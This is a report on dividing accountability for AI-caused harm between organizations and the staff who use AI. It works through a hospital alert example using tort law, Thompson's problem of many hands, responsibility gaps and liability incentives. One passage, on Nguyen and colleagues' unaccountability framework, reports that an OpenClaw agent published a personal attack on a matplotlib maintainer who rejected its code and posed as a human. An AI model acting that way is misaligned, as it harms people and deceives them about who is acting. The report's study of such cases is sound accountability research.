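# How to divide accountability for AI between an organization and the staff who use it

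## What it means for an organization and its staff both to be responsible

Hospitals, law firms and other employers give their staff artificial intelligence (AI) systems that flag, draft, rank or recommend. One part of the organization chooses the system, and someone else acts on its output. When the output is wrong and a person comes to harm, both may have contributed, and each may have thought the other was checking. Lawyers, managers and philosophers discuss how to divide accountability between the two, but they often mean different things by "accountability".

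In this report, the *deploying institution* is the organization that chooses an AI system and puts it into use under its own authority. The *individual user* is the employee or affiliated professional who works with the system and acts on its output.

### The hospital alert

Suppose a hospital has an AI committee that reviews and approves AI systems. The committee considers software that reads patients' vital signs and laboratory results and sends an alert when someone seems to be deteriorating. The committee finds the developer's accuracy figures good and approves the alert for every ward. Nobody has the job of tracking its accuracy afterwards. Over the next year the alert begins to miss more patients, because the hospital now admits older and sicker people than those in the developer's data.

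One night a nurse with a full ward thinks a patient looks slightly worse. The alert hasn't gone off, so the nurse feels reassured and puts off calling a doctor. By morning the patient has a lasting injury.

| | Could have known | Could have done | Could have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital management | That no post included monitoring the alert | Given someone that job, with time and data | Use of the alert anywhere in the hospital |
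| AI committee | That the accuracy figures came from a different mix of patients | Made approval conditional on regular local checks | The approval, or its renewal |
| Nurse | That this patient looked worse | Taken fresh observations and called a doctor | The delay for this one patient |

The nurse was at the bedside, where the hospital's managers were not, but had no way to learn how often the alert missed deteriorating patients. The hospital could have learned this. Misses are also harder for a nurse to notice than false alarms, because a miss produces no alert. A nurse discovers a false alarm by walking over to a patient who turns out to be fine, but a pattern of misses shows up only when somebody counts the patients across the whole hospital who deteriorated without an alert.

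Each party also had a decent reason to be less careful. The committee expected nurses to keep using their own judgment, and the nurse expected the hospital not to run an alert that didn't work.

The hospital and the nurse both caused the injury, on the test that *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adopts. The test defines a cause as a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. Here the set contains the patient's illness, the unmonitored alert and the nurse's delay. On the facts as supposed, if either the hospital's omission or the nurse's is removed, the remaining conditions no longer suffice. Because the test looks for any cause rather than the main one, finding that one party contributed does not clear the other. Causing a failure is also different from deserving blame for it, as *Designing for Accountable Agents*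 (2026) points out, and the more people contribute, the harder it is to attribute the failure to any one of them (the "problem of many hands").

### Four questions inside "who is responsible?"

Someone who asks who was responsible for the patient's injury could be asking any of these:

- Who must do a task beforehand?
- Who must explain afterwards?
- Who pays the victim?
- Who faces discipline?

Responsibility can mean the tasks and duties that come with a position, which Porter and colleagues call *role-responsibility*. They propose criteria for judging whether assigning a duty is sensible. The duty should be clear, suit its context, be achievable in practice given the person's abilities and support, and not conflict with their other duties. One of their examples of an unachievable duty is having to take over an autonomous vehicle instantaneously. "Nurses remain responsible for clinical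 judgment" is not very clear, since it leaves open whether a nurse should ever treat the absence of an alert as information.

**Explaining afterwards** is accountability in the strict sense. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify their conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organization, and the forum can be a superior, a court or an audit office. Bovens insists that accountability concerns past conduct and that openness alone is not enough. A hospital that published its alert's miss rate, with nobody obliged to take questions, would be transparent but not accountable in this sense.

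**Payment and discipline.** Bovens counts civil remedies and disciplinary measures among the possible consequences. The person who has to explain a mistake or face discipline does not necessarily have to pay for it. In 2003, according to Hansard, a British health minister told Parliament that National Health Service (NHS) bodies should not recover any of the costs of a negligence claim from the health professional concerned. The NHS body pays, but the professional may still have to answer a complaint.

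So the question of who is responsible in the alert case can have four different answers at once. The nurse was assigned to watch the patient, but nobody was assigned to watch the alert. The hospital's chief executive may have to explain the injury to a health regulator. The hospital's insurer pays the patient. A nursing board may discipline the nurse, or nobody may be disciplined. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) also separates legal liability from moral, managerial, organizational and professional responsibility. It starts from the premise that giving a cognitive task to a system does not by itself discharge the obligations of a human or institutional role. In the alert case, that premise applies to the committee as much as to the nurse.

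A hospital that mixes up the questions may pay the patient and consider the matter settled, yet still have no one monitoring the alert the following year.

### How an institution comes to owe money

*Vicarious liability* is an employer's liability for a wrong its employee commits at work, even if the employer was not at fault. According to the UNC School of Government's *Accidents Happen, But Who's Responsible?*, a claimant in North Carolina has to show that an employee's negligence caused the injury, that the employee worked for the defendant, and that the negligence occurred in the course of that work and while the employee was going about the employer's business.

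The limit is the "scope of employment". Courts look at the type of work and at the employee's motive, as Geistfeld (2024) explains. Watching patients is what the hospital employs the nurse to do, so this limit would give the injured patient little trouble. *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine* gives a close parallel: a hospital buys a sepsis-prediction algorithm, an emergency physician misreads its output, and a court holds the hospital vicariously liable. The article's rationale is that emergency patients choose the hospital and rarely choose the doctor. For the same reason, some courts have extended hospital liability to doctors who are not employees. (The wider reasons for making employers pay include spreading the cost of injuries.)

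*Corporate negligence* is an institution's own failure of care, such as careless selection of staff or equipment. The claimant need not prove that any individual user did wrong. *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine* gives a hypothetical example in which a health system with mainly older patients adopts an off-the-shelf AI tool that recommends blood-pressure treatment but was trained mostly on young, healthy people. The health system could be liable for resulting injuries because it chose a tool that did not fit its patients.

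A leading American statement of the doctrine comes from Pennsylvania's Supreme Court. Linda Thompson, who took an anticoagulant, entered Nason Hospital after a car accident, bled into her brain and lost the use of her left side. Her attending doctor held staff privileges, meaning the hospital's permission to treat patients there. The hospital argued that it had no duty to supervise her treatment. Justice Zappala (1991), in *Thompson v. Nason Hospital*, rejected that position and set out four duties that a hospital owes directly to its patients:

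1. to use reasonable care in maintaining safe and adequate facilities and equipment;
2. to select and retain only competent physicians;
3. to oversee everyone who practices medicine within its walls;
4. to adopt and enforce adequate rules and policies.

The hospital cannot delegate these duties. But the claimant must show that the hospital had "actual or constructive knowledge" of the defect or procedures that created the harm, and Pennsylvania courts have since repeated this requirement.

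That requirement matters a great deal for the alert, because nobody tracked its accuracy and so nobody at the hospital knew it was missing patients. If only actual knowledge counted, a hospital would strengthen its legal position by not measuring the alert's accuracy. Counting constructive knowledge too (roughly, what the hospital would have known if it had taken reasonable care) removes some of that perverse incentive. How much it removes depends on whether a court thinks a reasonable hospital would have monitored the alert.

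### Whether the employer can recover from the employee

An employer that pays for an employee's negligence may have a right to recover the money from that employee. The English authority is a case that began in 1949, when a lorry driver named Lister reversed into his father, who worked for the same company. The father won £1,600 from the company. Without the company's consent, its insurers then sued the son to get the money back, and won in the House of Lords. The British Ministry of Labour and National Service's *Lister v. The Romford Ice and Cold Storage Company Limited* (1959), a report by a committee of officials, describes the case. It remains good law, according to a March 2026 update to LawTeacher's *Lister v Romford Ice* (2018).

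Employers seldom use the right. The committee found only a few examples, including one in which a county court ordered a crane driver to repay £110 at £1 a month. The committee explained that no reasonable employer wants to charge staff for occasional, inevitable slips, and that an employer faced with serious misconduct usually just dismisses the person. In 1953 insurers also made a "gentleman's agreement" not to pursue employees without the employer's consent, except in cases of collusion or wilful misconduct. But the agreement covered injuries to fellow employees, not patients, so a nurse in the alert case would need some other protection, such as the NHS guidance.

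Some legislatures have reversed the employer's right to recover from the employee. New South Wales' *Employees Liability Act 1991 No 4* (1991) bars such recovery and requires the employer to indemnify the employee, except for serious and wilful misconduct or conduct unconnected with the job. The British committee had considered much the same reform in 1959 and thought it the least objectionable kind of legislation. It objected more strongly to abolishing the employee's liability, because a victim whose employer-defendant was insolvent would then have nobody to sue. Section 2802 of the California Labor Code (2023) is worded more broadly than the New South Wales law and requires employers to indemnify employees for necessary losses that follow directly from doing their jobs.

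Courts can also divide damages between an organization and its employee. In *Jones v Manchester Corporation* (1952), a doctor who had qualified five months earlier gave an anaesthetic negligently and the patient died. She and the hospital board each demanded that the other cover the whole award. The Court of Appeal put 80 percent on the board and 20 percent on her, as Luntz (2006) recounts in *Standard of care in contribution proceedings*. Lord Justice Denning reasoned that inexperience and lack of supervision are no defence against the injured person but do reduce what the employer can demand from the employee. He called it "in the highest degree unjust" for a board to use inexperienced doctors without adequate supervision and then throw all the responsibility onto them. A hospital that gives its nurses an unmonitored alert and no training in its weaknesses looks much like that board, although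 *Jones* did not involve a machine.

### Dividing a loss of 100,000 dollars

Suppose that a court values the injury at 100,000 dollars and puts 70 percent of the fault on the institution and 30 percent on the user. The rule of apportionment determines how much the victim can collect from each. Under *joint and several liability*, the victim can collect the full 100,000 dollars from either one. Under *several liability*, each pays only its own share of the award, which is 70,000 dollars for the institution and 30,000 dollars for the user.

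| Rule | If the user can pay | If the user cannot pay |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | 100,000 dollars | 100,000 dollars, all from the institution |
| Several liability, user not an employee or agent | 100,000 dollars | 70,000 dollars |
| Several liability, institution also answers for its employee's share | 100,000 dollars | 100,000 dollars, all from the institution |

Under joint and several liability, an institution that pays all the damages can generally claim the user's 30,000-dollar share from the user as *contribution*, unless a rule like the one in New South Wales forbids it. If the user has no money, the institution bears that loss, whereas under plain several liability the victim does.

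Several liability can leave a victim with compensation for only a small part of their losses. Heald's *State Farm Insurance Cos. v. Premier Manufactured Systems, Inc.* describes an Arizona dispute over a leaking water filter that caused $19,270.86 of damage. The parties agreed to assign 75 percent of the fault to one supplier, which had gone out of business without insurance. The claimant could collect only the other 25 percent, about $4,800.

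The Arizona Legislature's *Joint and several liability abolished; exception; apportionment of degrees of fault; definitions* has an exception under which a party still answers for the share of anyone who acted as its "agent or servant", so if the nurse is an employee, the hospital owes the nurse's 30,000 dollars as well as its own 70,000. The exception does not cover an independent professional whom the law does not treat as the hospital's agent, such as a doctor who practices there under privileges. Two patients with identical injuries from the same alert could therefore receive different sums because of an employment contract they have not seen.

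The choice of rule also matters to the user when the hospital cannot pay. Joint and several liability leaves a user who was 30 percent at fault owing the full 100,000 dollars, while several liability caps the debt at 30,000. The American Law Institute's restatement of the subject, for which Powers and Green were the reporters, sets out five alternative tracks, including an intermediate rule that makes joint liability depend on a threshold share of fault. With a threshold of 50 percent, the hospital would be liable for the whole loss and the user for only 30,000 dollars.

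### The question, and what could answer it

Every one of these rules moves money after the injury. None of them, on its face, gives anyone the job of counting missed patients. A rule about payment may still change who checks, if the prospect of paying makes someone more careful, but that needs evidence. The practical question is this: *which division of accountability leaves no task without an owner, and no owner without the means to do it?*

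The alert case fails the first half because nobody owned the monitoring. The obvious fix, a hospital policy making nurses responsible for verifying the alert, could fail the second half. The task would have an owner, but patients would be no safer, because a nurse cannot work out a miss rate from one ward at night. The policy would therefore break Porter and colleagues' requirement that a duty be achievable with the support available.

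Several different kinds of evidence bear on the question. Philosophical argument can show when sharing a responsibility reduces anyone's part in it. Economic theory predicts how much care each party will take under a given payment rule. Hospital credentialing has a long record of dividing duties between an institution and its professionals, although it involves vetting people, not software. Experiments can directly test whether people check less when others share the task, and whom jurors blame, but their settings are artificial. Reports on AI committees describe what institutions do after approval. Statutes and professional rules set out duties, but they are weaker evidence of whether anyone performs them.

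Court and workplace cases show who paid or lost a job, but only in disputes that became public, and few court cases have involved AI. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, Mello and Guha (2024) reviewed 803 court cases and analyzed 51 decisions about physical injury. Those 51 decisions covered all kinds of software, both inside and outside medicine.

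## Why shared responsibility can leave nobody responsible

In the alert case, the nurse and the AI committee each had some reason to think the other was being careful. Government offices had the same problem long before hospitals used AI. Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called it the problem of many hands. He argued that the two usual responses, blaming the person at the top of the hierarchy or blaming the organization as a whole, both distort the idea of responsibility.

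### Blaming only the top, or only the group

Blaming the leader is unfair when they could not have prevented the failure, and it can also let others escape blame. Thompson wrote in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) that a political leader who ritually "takes responsibility" typically suffers few consequences, and that the search for other responsible people often stops there. If the hospital's chief executive apologizes for an alert she had never heard of, people may lose interest in who approved it without local checks.

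If only the organization is to blame, then either all its members are equally blameworthy or none of them is. A committee member who objected to the alert is judged the same as one who pushed it through. Individuals also bear many of the consequences when an organization is sanctioned, and they have to carry out any reforms. Thompson accepts that organizations should sometimes pay fines, but he objects to holding *only* organizations responsible.

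Thompson's alternative sets two conditions, which Dobel (1988) quotes in *Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity* from Thompson's 1987 book. An official is morally responsible for an outcome only if the official's act or omission was a cause of it, and the official did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Thompson calls his causal test "deliberately weak". It requires only that the outcome would not have happened without the person's act or omission. Many people will meet that test, so it is mostly the second condition that distinguishes among them, and it allows for degrees. Someone with more knowledge or more power to act is more responsible than someone with less.

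People also remain responsible for what they did in earlier jobs. Dobel recounts that Thompson blamed Abe Beame, mayor of New York during the city's fiscal crisis, for accounting practices from his time as the city's controller and budget director, which had helped cause the crisis. Thompson did not blame him for what he had to do as mayor to control it. By the same reasoning, a committee member who approved the alert and then changed jobs is still responsible for the approval.

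Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, examines the excuses that people in organizations tend to give:

- *"If I hadn't done it, someone else would have."* If this excuses one nurse who trusted the alert, it excuses every nurse who would have done the same, and then nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of any other sufficient action.
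- *"I didn't know."* Ignorance excuses only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. The AI committee need not have foreseen that older patients would arrive. It is enough that the committee should have known that errors of this kind were probable.
- *"I had no choice."* This usually means that the choices were all unpleasant. A nurse with a full ward may have had to delay one patient's observations to take another's, so a fair judgment has to start from the options that were really open to her.

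Thompson also recommends describing the outcome precisely. It may be impossible to say who caused "the harm from the alert" but much easier to say who approved the alert without asking for local checks.

### A committee that errs with nobody at fault

Sometimes everyone involved has a valid excuse. Ibo van de Poel and colleagues define the problem of many hands as a situation in which it is reasonable to hold a group morally responsible for an outcome, but not reasonable to hold any individual member responsible for it. On their account, there may be no individual culprit, so the problem isn't always that the culprit is hard to find.

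Suppose three reviewers vote on the hospital alert. Under the committee's rule, the alert passes if a majority agrees that it meets each of three conditions: it is accurate for this hospital's patients, nurses have time to check patients for themselves, and someone tracks the cases it misses. Each reviewer is an expert on one condition and relies on paperwork for the other two, and that paperwork looks fine.

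| | Accurate here | Nurses have time | Misses tracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | No | Yes | Yes |
| Senior nurse | Yes | No | Yes |
| Data manager | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each expert is right about their own subject, so the alert fails all three conditions, and the committee approves it. If the chair had asked for a single overall verdict, all three reviewers would have voted to reject it. (This is a version of what theorists of collective decisions call the discursive dilemma.)

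Every reviewer meets Thompson's causal condition. The statistician's "yes" on nurses' time, for example, was necessary for the majority on that point. But each reviewer relied on papers they had good reason to trust when casting their mistaken votes, so each has the excuse of ignorance. The committee as a whole has a much weaker excuse, because its members between them knew enough to reject the alert.

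The gap in responsibility may not last long. Once the chair reads out the votes, the statistician learns that two people who know less about accuracy have outvoted her, and if she says nothing, she can no longer plead ignorance. Whoever adopted the rule that lets non-experts outvote the expert on each condition may also have to answer for it.

### Making someone responsible for the design

Thompson argues that even after investigators have given every individual a fair share of the blame, the harm often exceeds anything those individuals did. His remedy is to ask next who is responsible for how the organization works. He says investigators should separate individual errors from structural defects, and the organization should name particular people to monitor its structure and change it, or recommend changes. If these overseers neglect that duty, everyone will know whom to blame for the next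 failure, even if many people contributed to it.

Thompson asks that overseers be independent, so that they don't act under pressure, and knowledgeable, so that they don't act in ignorance. Either pressure or ignorance would give them an excuse. The two requirements can conflict, because the people who know an organization best have usually worked in it and have friends there. He describes this as a challenge for designers and does not claim to have solved it.

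Before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the US agency that regulated offshore drilling also had the job of promoting it. After the spill, the government split the agency into three. A hospital committee that has to both speed up the adoption of AI and judge its safety has a similar conflict.

Thompson's other examples include the commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001. It declined to judge individuals and blamed a "failure of imagination". Thompson complains that reformers couldn't tell from phrases such as "information was not shared" which office to redesign. He doesn't insist on publishing names, but he thinks someone has to find out who made which decision and what else they could have done.

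Thompson wants new posts or bodies for oversight, and thinks adding it to existing job descriptions is not enough. He admits the irony of treating a problem of many hands by adding more hands, but argues that the new overseers would have precisely defined duties and no other task or interest to compete with them. He also warns that adding layers of overseers tends to duplicate work and raises the question of who oversees the top layer.

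This proposal is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. Thompson himself calls his cases "illustrative sketches". Overseers might also make the people they supervise less careful, which experiments on shared checking can test.

### When a procedure creates a gap

The order in which people act, and what each of them can block, also affects whether anyone is responsible. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, study this formally. They call an agent *counterfactually responsible* for a bad outcome if the agent had an action that would have guaranteed its prevention, whatever the others did. A *responsibility gap* occurs when the bad outcome happens and no agent meets that definition. *Diffusion* occurs when two or more agents meet it at once. (Elsewhere in the literature, "diffusion of responsibility" means that each person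 does less because others share the task. In the formal model it describes only who had the power to prevent the outcome.)

One of their examples is a dance team of one woman, Ann, and two men, Bob and Charles. The rules require a woman and a man to wear the same color. Each dancer owns a red, a white and a blue costume, but each turns up in a different color.

| Situation | Who could have guaranteed prevention | Result |
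|---|---|---|
| All three dancers choose at the same time | Nobody | Gap |
| Ann chooses first, then Bob, then Charles | Bob and Charles | Diffusion |
| Bob chooses first, then Charles, then Ann | Ann | One person responsible |
| Two factories pollute a river, and the fish die only if both do | Both factories | Diffusion |
| A prisoner gets clemency only if a board and then a governor support it, and the board refuses | Nobody | Gap |

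Taking turns helps the dancers because each one sees the earlier choices. It doesn't help the prisoner, because the governor might have refused even if the board had agreed, and the governor cannot overrule the board. It also cannot prevent the diffusion of responsibility among the factories, because each could already have saved the fish by itself.

The hospital and the nurse are in the same position as the factories because either could have prevented the injury. Responsibility was therefore spread between them, but there was no gap. A hospital could create a gap by requiring both the ward and the AI committee to agree before anyone switches off a failing alert. Neither could then guarantee that the alert is switched off, just as neither the board nor the governor could guarantee clemency. Letting either the ward or the committee switch it off closes that gap, but spreads responsibility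 between them.

The three reviewers also had a responsibility gap if they voted simultaneously, because any two of them could outvote the third. If they had voted aloud in the order of the table, the senior nurse and the data manager could each have blocked the alert by joining the statistician in voting "no" on accuracy. Hearing the expert's view first would also have given them a reason to do so.

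Jiang and Naumov's main result concerns how hard it is to check a procedure for these defects when a logical formula describes it and every agent acts once in a fixed order. A procedure is gap-free if, *for every* course of events that ends badly, *there is* an agent with an action that would have prevented the bad outcome *for every* choice by the later agents. Because of these three alternating quantifiers, the problem belongs to a class called Π₃, and they prove that it is Π₃-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in the class. Checking for diffusion is easier, with only two alternating quantifiers, and is Π₂-complete. Checking that a procedure has neither defect is also only Π₂-complete, which surprised them because adding a requirement to a Π₃ problem would normally leave it at least as hard.

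They conclude that no efficient procedure can do these checks in general. This matters for long approval chains with complicated rules, but a hospital with four or five parties can list the possibilities in a table and check them by hand.

The definition is also limited because it tracks power and ignores fault. In another of their examples, a driver brakes at a yellow light and a lorry hits him from behind. The lorry was too heavy to stop in time, so only the driver in front could have guaranteed no collision. He is counterfactually responsible, although he was trying to obey the law. Thompson's test also gives a different answer in the clemency case. If the board and the governor both refuse, Thompson would count each of them as a cause, because either refusal would have been enough to doom the prisoner. A looser test of causation therefore removes some formal "gaps", but the reviewers'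 gap is harder to remove because their excuse was ignorance.

### Blaming the computer and blaming the nurse

Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996, as one of four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, revisits the barriers for machine learning. In her 1996 account, people are blameworthy when their faulty action causes harm, and accountable when they step forward to answer for it. Each barrier makes it less likely that anyone will step forward.

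When *many hands* are involved, it is hard to tell who caused the harm. Nissenbaum observed that the most visible cause of an accident is often far from where people made the decisions that led to it. In the alert case, the visible cause was at the bedside, but a committee had made the decision in a meeting room.

People treat software errors, or "bugs", as an unavoidable hazard, which hides fault. Cooper and colleagues think this excuse is more plausible for machine learning, where some statistical error is unavoidable. They imagine a skin-cancer classifier with an expected accuracy of 94 percent. That means about 60 errors among 1,000 patients. If accuracy slips to 90 percent, there will be about 100 errors, and a patient's file may not show whether an error was one of the expected 60.

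*The computer as scapegoat* is the habit of blaming the computer without looking for the people responsible. Nissenbaum compares it to blaming the bullet for a shooting. The last barrier, *ownership without liability*, arises when software companies keep the benefits of owning a product but disclaim responsibility for it in their license terms. A hospital that accepts such terms may have only its own staff to share the cost of a failure with.

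Blame can also fall on a person who had little control over what happened. Madeleine Elish called this position the *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system and its reputation. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. Many people have since applied the idea to the 2018 Uber test-car crash, after which prosecutors charged the safety driver.

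This can occur together with a responsibility gap, even though it looks like the opposite. A hospital might discipline the nurse, close the case and still have nobody monitoring the alert. Thompson's complaint that people stop investigating once a leader has accepted the blame applies just as well to staff at the bottom of the hierarchy.

The formal model helps explain how a well-meant procedure can create a crumple zone. The best order for the dancers let Ann choose last, which made her solely responsible. A hospital does something similar when it tells nurses to make the final decision on every patient. But Jiang and Naumov assume that each agent knows all the earlier actions, and the nurse did not know that nobody was monitoring the alert. It is fair to blame someone for going last only if they also have the information and the power to put things right.

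### Whether AI creates a new kind of gap

Philosophers disagree about whether responsibility gaps are peculiar to AI. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that they aren't, and that AI responsibility gaps reduce to one of two older problems, depending on what kind of agency we attribute to the AI. Either the gap is a problem of many hands, or we give up on finding a responsible individual and accept that a collective can be a responsible agent. Porter and colleagues take a view close to the first when they call AI an "exacerbated case" of many hands.

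In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue that in some arrangements of people, systems and institutions, there is nobody who could explain the conduct, submit to judgment and face consequences. They call this "constitutive AI unaccountability". In their view, no effort within such an arrangement can produce accountability, so the arrangement itself has to change. They therefore disagree with the usual assumption that better standards, audits and institutions can remove the barriers to accountability.

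Nguyen and colleagues built their framework of 20 conditions from 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals. They then applied it to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that carries out long tasks with little supervision. One OpenClaw agent wrote and published a personal attack on a maintainer of the programming library matplotlib who had rejected its code. The agent posed as a human, and for over a week nobody could identify the person running it. Nguyen and colleagues found 17 of the 20 conditions in this case.

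OpenClaw is an extreme example, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge, and an employer is in a very different position. A hospital knows which systems it has approved and which nurse was on duty, and a court can order it to pay. The framework also allows for this difference. It places the conditions on a continuum, and accountability is conceptually impossible only at the far end. Nguyen and colleagues' example of that extreme is an attempt to hold the AI itself accountable, when it cannot experience punishment or remorse. They put responsibility that is spread within one organization at the near end, and think clear allocation and tracking may fix it. Their argument therefore gives a hospital a good reason not to treat the alert as the responsible party, but no reason to conclude that nobody can be held responsible.

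Two of their other conditions fit the alert case better. One is the gradual decay of oversight as systems and staff change. The other is "nominal responsibility", in which the person formally responsible lacks the authority to intervene. Nominal responsibility resembles Elish's crumple zone, but the evidence for it is slight: three coded passages in the papers and three in the interviews.

The reductive view seems right that this kind of problem is an old one, since missing knowledge, missing power and too many contributors were all familiar to Thompson in 1980. But AI makes the missing knowledge harder for an individual user to get, because nobody at the bedside can see an error rate like the alert's.

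## The case for making the organization pay

Supporters of *enterprise liability* would hold the organization that runs an activity liable for harm, instead of its individual staff, partly because the organization can learn things its staff cannot, such as an alert's error rate. Under the "exclusive" version, a patient could sue only the hospital. The patient would still have to prove that someone there was negligent, but the hospital would be liable whatever that person's employment contract said.

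### Why the hospital and not the nurse

The main argument for making the organization pay is that it can change the system. Peters (2009), in *Making Hospitals Accountable*, points out that several doctors, nurses and technicians usually care for each hospital patient, and that only the hospital can see the whole process. He cites a 2007 study of emergency departments by Allen Kachalia and colleagues, in which nearly all the misdiagnoses examined involved a weakness in the system, such as a poor handoff, an excessive workload or a test result that never reached the right clinician. Individual error usually contributed as well.

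Hospitals also have more to gain financially from preventing injuries than individual doctors do. Insurers adjust a hospital's premiums each year according to its past payouts. They generally don't do this for individual doctors, so a careful doctor pays about as much for insurance as a careless one. Peters explains in *Resuscitating hospital enterprise liability* that one doctor faces too few claims for past claims to predict future ones.

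Most doctors think lawsuits are largely random, and they have some reason to. *Enterprise Liability and the Emerging Managed Health Care System* (Sage, 1997) cites a study of New York hospitals in 1984, which found that for every valid claim there were five over care that reviewers did not consider negligent.

An organization can spread a large loss across many patients and services and, unlike a nurse, can usually pay the victim in full. Lawsuits also cost less with a single defendant. About a quarter of malpractice suits involve more than one, and Sage reports that the costs of running the malpractice system consume well over half of premiums or awards.

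Finally, the organization supervises its staff. Peters compares hospitals with airlines, whose pilots aren't expected to buy their own liability insurance. The airline is liable for its pilots' mistakes, so it works with them on guidelines for takeoff and landing.

In the alert example, the argument about changing the system is the strongest one for making the hospital pay. The arguments about money would also favor suing any other large, solvent company, including the software's developer, but only the hospital could have compared the alert's output with what happened to its own patients.

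### From a law-reform study to the Clinton health plan

In the mid-1980s, when liability premiums were rising fast, the American Law Institute commissioned a study of whether businesses should bear more responsibility for injuries. Abraham, Rabin and Weiler recall in *Enterprise Responsibility for Personal Injury* that premiums had levelled off by the time the study appeared in the early 1990s.

Two law professors, Kenneth Abraham and Paul Weiler, developed the medical version. Since the 1960s, courts had been making hospitals liable for more of their doctors' negligence. In *Enterprise Medical Liability and the Evolution of the American Health Care System*, Abraham and Weiler argued that hospitals should be liable for all malpractice by affiliated doctors. They explained how hospitals could adopt the rule voluntarily, and thought it might eventually lead to compensation without proof of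 fault.

Sage saw a practical difficulty in that most hospitals had no contract with their doctors beyond staff privileges. If hospitals took over the liability, the cost of premiums would shift to them from doctors unless the health insurers and government programs that paid both adjusted their rates.

In 1993 President Clinton's health care task force considered a different version, which put the liability on health plans that would have received a fixed annual payment to insure people and arrange their care. A fixed budget gives a plan a reason to skimp on care, and the task force's advisers saw liability for bad outcomes as a way to offset that. Sage helped lead the administration's work on malpractice reform. In the design he describes, patients could not sue the plan's doctors, and the plan could not demand that doctors reimburse it, although it could adjust their pay.

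The idea became public in April 1993 and met opposition from almost every side:

- Doctors took it as a sign that large corporations were about to run medicine. They feared that plans would drop doctors who attracted lawsuits and interfere in treatment. One medical leader complained that the proposal violated his "constitutional right to be sued".
- The managed care industry protested that it could not control what doctors did.
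- Insurance companies owned by doctors stood to lose business, and many had close ties to medical societies.
- Malpractice lawyers already knew how to sue doctors and hospitals, and had little experience of suing health plans.

Abraham and Weiler note in a second article, *Enterprise Medical Liability and the Choice of the Responsible Enterprise*, that the bill that went to Congress kept only demonstration projects. Congress never passed the bill.

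Within five years many of the opponents had changed sides. Health plans had begun to restrict treatment anyway, while insisting that doctors remained responsible for its quality. Doctors' organizations, including the American Medical Association, now wanted the plans to be liable. In 1997 Texas became the first state to pass a law specifically making managed care organizations liable for careless treatment decisions.

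The 1993 defeat is weak evidence against enterprise liability as a policy, because people were mostly reacting to managed care. The doctors' change of mind is more informative, because it came once organizations were making decisions that doctors could be sued for. A nurse whose hospital tells her to rely on an alert has much the same complaint.

### Who takes care under each rule

The choice of rule can change behavior. Suppose an alert is expected to cause $40,000 of harm a year. The hospital can monitor it for $12,000, which prevents $20,000 of that harm. The clinician can check patients independently, which costs $6,000 in time and effort and prevents another $10,000. Both precautions are worth taking because each prevents more harm than it costs. With both in place, $10,000 of harm remains and the precautions cost $18,000, for a total of $28,000.

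| Rule | Hospital monitors | Clinician checks | Remaining harm | Harm plus precautions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays half of all harm, regardless of fault | No | No | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Each has a separate duty, and whoever breaches it bears the harm | Yes | Yes | 10,000 | 28,000 |
| Hospital pays for everything and can observe the check | Yes | Yes | 10,000 | 28,000 |
| Hospital pays for everything and cannot observe the check | Yes | No | 20,000 | 32,000 |

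If the hospital and the clinician each pay for half of the harm, neither acts to prevent it. Monitoring would prevent 20,000 dollars of harm, but the hospital would spend 12,000 dollars on it to save only 10,000. The clinician would spend 6,000 dollars to save 5,000.

**Separate duties.** Now suppose that a party that breaches its duty pays for all the remaining harm, and that the two parties split it equally if both breach. A clinician who skips the check owes 20,000 dollars if the hospital monitors, and half of 40,000, also 20,000, if it doesn't. The check costs only 6,000, so the clinician does it in both cases. A hospital that fails to monitor owes 30,000 dollars if the clinician checks and 20,000 if the clinician doesn't, so it prefers to spend 12,000 on monitoring. Each party meets its duty whatever it expects the other to do, so neither has a reason to rely on the other.

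If the hospital pays for everything, it spends 12,000 dollars on monitoring to save 20,000. It would also like the clinician to check, because that saves it another 10,000. If it can tell whether the clinician checks, it can make checking part of the job or pay the clinician between 6,000 and 10,000 dollars to do it. If it can't see whether the check happens, a clinician who cares only about money skips it.

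The separate duties look best, but they have two weaknesses. The first is that patients bear the last 10,000 dollars of harm themselves, because nobody breached a duty. The hospital could pay for this harm too without weakening anyone's incentives. Monitoring and paying would cost it 22,000 dollars, which is less than the 30,000 it would owe if it didn't monitor.

The other weakness is that a court, like the hospital, has to know whether the clinician checked. Without a record, the court can't enforce the duty any better than the hospital can. Under either rule, good information about whether clinicians check is what gets them to do it.

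The example also assumes that every injured patient claims compensation. Peters reports that only 2 to 3 percent of patients injured by negligence do. At 3 percent, monitoring would save the hospital only 600 dollars in compensation, so even full liability wouldn't lead it to spend 12,000 dollars on monitoring. The share who claim may be even lower for missed alerts, because patients may not know that an alert should have gone off.

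### Why no fixed split works

No fixed split of the harm, half and half or otherwise, will make both the hospital and the clinician act. The hospital will monitor only if it bears at least 60 percent of the harm, because monitoring costs 12,000 dollars, which is 60 percent of the 20,000 dollars of harm it prevents. The clinician must also bear at least 60 percent, because acting costs the clinician 6,000 dollars and prevents 10,000 dollars of harm. Together, these minimum shares add up to 120 percent of the harm.

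The hospital can't solve this by paying patients in full and then docking the clinician's pay by 60 percent of the harm. It would then bear 40 percent of the harm, so monitoring would save it only 8,000 dollars.

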